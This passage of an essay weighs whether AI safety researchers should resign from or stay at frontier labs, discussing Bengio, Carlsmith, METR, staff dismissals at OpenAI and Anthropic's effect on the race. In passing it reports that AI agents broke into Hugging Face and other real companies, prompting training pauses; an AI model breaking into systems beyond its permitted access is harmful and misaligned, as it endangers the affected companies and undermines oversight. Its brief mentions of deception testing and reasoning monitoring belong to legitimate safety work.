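The sixth premise depends heavily on what LawZero can achieve. Bengio reports that Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it in October and that it plans to secure billions more. But $200 million is about a twentieth of what Anthropic reportedly spent on research compute in 2025. Critics doubt that LawZero's approach is technically sound and fear that, even if it is, it will arrive too late to matter. Bengio also has an interest in the conclusion, since LawZero needs recruits, though he presumably founded it because he already believed most of the premises.

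Resignations would have to become much more common to slow AI progress directly. Suppose the frontier labs have 5,000 researchers between them and 50 leave the industry for good. Ryan Greenblatt's formula makes progress proportional to labour^0.55 for a given amount of compute, so 1% less labour slows progress by 0.55%, or about two days a year. If each of the 50 did as much as ten ordinary researchers, the delay would be about 19 days a year. AI agents that can do some of their work would shorten the delay.

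### The case for staying

Joe Carlsmith, who is nearly as worried as Bengio, gives the fullest defence of working at a lab in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). In it he explains why he was moving from a charitable funder to Anthropic to help write the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He believes that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world wouldn't let any of them try.

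Carlsmith joined Anthropic anyway because he thinks it probably does more good than harm. A frontier company can study the most capable models and publish what it finds, show that careful testing is practical, and support regulation with unusual credibility. But he isn't sure, and his argument doesn't depend on it. An employee normally adds to whatever the company is already doing, so working for a harmful company is harmful by default. Carlsmith thinks some jobs are still worth doing at a company that does net harm, and gives Hubinger's safety work as an example.

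This answers the simplest case for leaving, which treats everyone at a lab as equally responsible for what it does, but it is a much weaker defence for someone who trains models. Coxon and Zarkesh both worked on making models more capable, so their work served the same goal as the company.

Some people argue that outsiders are better placed to restrain the labs, because the labs have strong incentives to resist. Carlsmith replies that a slowdown mainly gives people time for safety research, which somebody still has to do, and that labs can help bring about a slowdown by sharing evidence of danger. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that lab employees signed in July, gives some support to the second point. It asked the US government to back an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. Its signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared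 Kaplan of Anthropic, whose signatures would hardly have carried as much weight if they had worked outside the labs.

Carlsmith mostly concedes another objection, that Anthropic already employs too much of the world's safety talent. If all those people share a blind spot, there may be nobody elsewhere who can correct it. The careers charity 80,000 Hours has added to the concentration by recommending jobs at Anthropic to engineers. Carlsmith says he is "biting the bullet" because his kind of work is more useful at Anthropic than anywhere else.

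He also worried about losing his freedom to speak. Before he joined Anthropic, they agreed that he would need its approval only to publish writing about his own work there, and he says he would treat serious limits on his writing as a strong reason to leave. Someone afraid of rationalising can protect herself by deciding in advance what would make her resign. Otherwise, she can use the argument that a rival would be worse to justify staying whatever the lab does.

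Commenters on Carlsmith's post argued most about money. One asked why someone who helps decide how Claude should behave would accept shares that could lose value if he found a problem. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, but wasn't willing to turn down so much money lightly, partly because he could give some of it away. Another Anthropic employee said shares had almost no effect on their judgement, and their friends and colleagues were a far bigger source of bias. Somebody pointed out that people often don't notice what is influencing them. Bengio and Zarkesh would probably agree, since both say they were slow to see it in themselves.

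Hubinger's job shows what a worried insider can do. When he joined Anthropic in 2023, he called its strategy reasonable but said he was quite uncertain about it. Hubinger, who posts as evhub, later wrote in *evhub's Shortform* that one of the main responsibilities of his Alignment Stress-Testing team was to find where Anthropic might be making a mistake about safety, and he asked the public for examples. An outsider could not do this job as well, because so much of the relevant information is secret. One commenter praised the team's work but doubted that it would ever challenge the beliefs behind Anthropic's whole strategy.

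The case for staying usually assumes that a responsible lab can do something useful with its lead. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) interprets Anthropic's plan as racing to the most capable AI it can still control, then pausing to use its lead over competitors for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month, which is very little time to solve a problem that years of work haven't solved. But CA23 also accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices, and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

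In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) is unsure whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone because you expect to do it more safely than others. But he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary. By that standard, an employee who only makes her own project safer hasn't done enough. Bengio's letter quotes Coxon describing many of his former colleagues in roughly those terms, as people who had accepted that the race was happening.

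Insiders' influence also has practical limits. Carlsmith warns against justifying a job at Anthropic by the good things it might do that would badly hurt its business. Zarkesh, who saw this from inside, was gradually disturbed by how much it took for the company to make any decision that risked falling behind. A worried employee can therefore probably win improvements that hardly affect the business, such as better tests, but should expect to lose when safety would hurt it badly.

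### Watchdogs and public attention

Researchers who leave can take their knowledge to an organisation that checks the labs, as Joe Benton did when he left Anthropic for METR. Benton wants labs to disclose how fast their models are improving, report accidents and near misses, and let outsiders verify that they follow their own safety rules. He is more optimistic about the technology for a slowdown than about the politics, and points out that companies could currently be sued under competition law if they agreed to restrain themselves together.

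Other former lab employees have founded watchdogs. Huxiu's *顶尖AI研究员纷纷离职* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Magazine article, gives the auditing organisation AVERI as an example. The magazine interviewed eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. According to the summary, most knew about the dangers before they joined but later came to trust the companies' leaders less.

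METR and similar groups are small, so one experienced recruit may make a much bigger difference there than at a lab. But these groups also depend on people who stay at the labs. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR when METR investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He was one of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 for allegedly mishandling information. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to the company's safety overseers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny breaking the rules as they stood at the time. They also fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal to justify limiting METR's access, although Sam Altman had publicly promised in September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. If every sympathetic insider left, METR would have more staff but might find it harder to learn about the labs.

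A resignation can also reach people who never read safety research. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that public attention to AI risk surged in the days after Coxon's post. They add that the labs' chief executives drove it higher by calling for a slowdown, so Coxon's post doesn't account for all of the increase.

The attention did force at least one lab leader to face a direct question. Soares describes a September interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei whether he really believed AI could kill all humans. Amodei instead said that Coxon hadn't mainly been worried about Anthropic. Coxon denied this almost immediately. A critic who had stayed at the company would have found it much harder to contradict its chief executive in public.

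Not everyone who gets this attention wants it. Mrinank Sharma wrote in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he had only meant to say goodbye before a period of quiet, and hadn't expected invitations from podcasts and news programmes. It is unclear how long public interest lasts after a resignation, or whether it changes what labs do.

### When leavers start or join a rival

A group of people who left OpenAI, largely over safety, founded Anthropic. Their departure is the most consequential one over ethics so far, and it may have made AI more dangerous if it sped up the race between labs.

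Zarkesh argues that Anthropic has accelerated AI by pushing the frontier itself, by giving Chinese developers models to copy through distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, and by pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself. He doesn't attribute this to bad motives. If you think your lab is the one most likely to do good, keeping it ahead looks like a moral duty, and it becomes easier to compromise on safety to keep the lead. He describes how Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. Along the way it dropped a commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions.

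He also thinks this reasoning makes cooperation harder. Anthropic justifies its speed by distrusting its competitors, so a kinder view of OpenAI would weaken Anthropic's case for its own work. Since every possible agreement has flaws, he worries that the company will find good reasons to reject any slowdown agreement that would set it back against competitors. He calls OpenAI's decision to publish its pretraining record a true olive branch, because labs guard that information closely and OpenAI had no promise that others would do the same. He grants that OpenAI may also expect to benefit from limits based on pretraining. Eight days after the letter appeared, Kaplan published his upper limit on the training compute of most 2026 Claude models. That disclosure is much smaller, but it is at least a sign that Anthropic is willing to talk.

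It is hard to know how fast AI would have developed without Anthropic. OpenAI released ChatGPT before Anthropic had released anything, and Google would have competed with it anyway. Carlsmith feels worse when he imagines today's industry without Anthropic, but he notes that one has to imagine what its employees would be doing instead. Some would be making OpenAI faster, and others might be at nonprofits or have left AI. Zarkesh himself credits Anthropic with setting important precedents for safety and publishing valuable alignment research. His claim about speed is plausible, since Anthropic now sells more than OpenAI and competition usually makes companies hurry. Well-informed people at the same company disagree about whether the gains in safety were worth it.

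A researcher who moves to an existing rival does less to speed up the race, because her old lab loses her when the new one gains her. The effect on safety work depends more on which lab needs her. Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, which already had a strong reputation for safety, while VKTR's *A world in peril* reports that the safety researcher Dylan Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI in early 2026. If extra safety staff help most where there are fewest of them, Scandinaro's move may have reduced the total danger more than Leike's did, even though people would normally call Leike's the ethical choice.

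### How safety work changed afterwards

The labs don't publish consistent figures for how many people and chips they assign to safety, so outsiders can't compare a lab's safety resources in the year before a departure with those in the year after.

OpenAI lost researchers and dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024, but it was still able to hire experienced safety researchers later. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Jasmine Wang had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception. At OpenAI they worked on evaluations, on structured arguments that a system is safe, and on whether people can monitor a model by reading its reasoning. It is unknown whether these hires made up for what OpenAI had lost.

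Wang's time at OpenAI shows how much influence one employee can have. According to the letter she wrote with Korbak and Balesni, she coined the term "pacing" for deliberately controlling the speed of AI progress, and 394 OpenAI employees signed the statement that popularized it. She then lost her job. Korbak and colleagues write that their dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside experts. All three have an obvious grievance, and nobody has published a survey of the remaining staff. If they are right, dismissing researchers can damage safety work well beyond the loss of their own contributions, because their colleagues become less willing to speak up.

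Anthropic's record after its recent departures looks better. Zarkesh reports that it has brought in external evaluators, delayed its next frontier pretraining run and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. These steps are expensive and count against his own complaint that the company rarely risks its position. They also came around the time he, Benton and Coxon left.

The departures may have contributed, but there were other causes too. AI agents had broken into real companies, and more than a thousand lab employees had asked for ways to slow down. Nolan reports that by early September both Anthropic and OpenAI had already taken steps to pause training while they investigated those incidents, partly in response to employees' concerns. Coxon had resigned only a day or so earlier, so his resignation can't explain the pauses. OpenAI's pause didn't last long. The company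 told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra.
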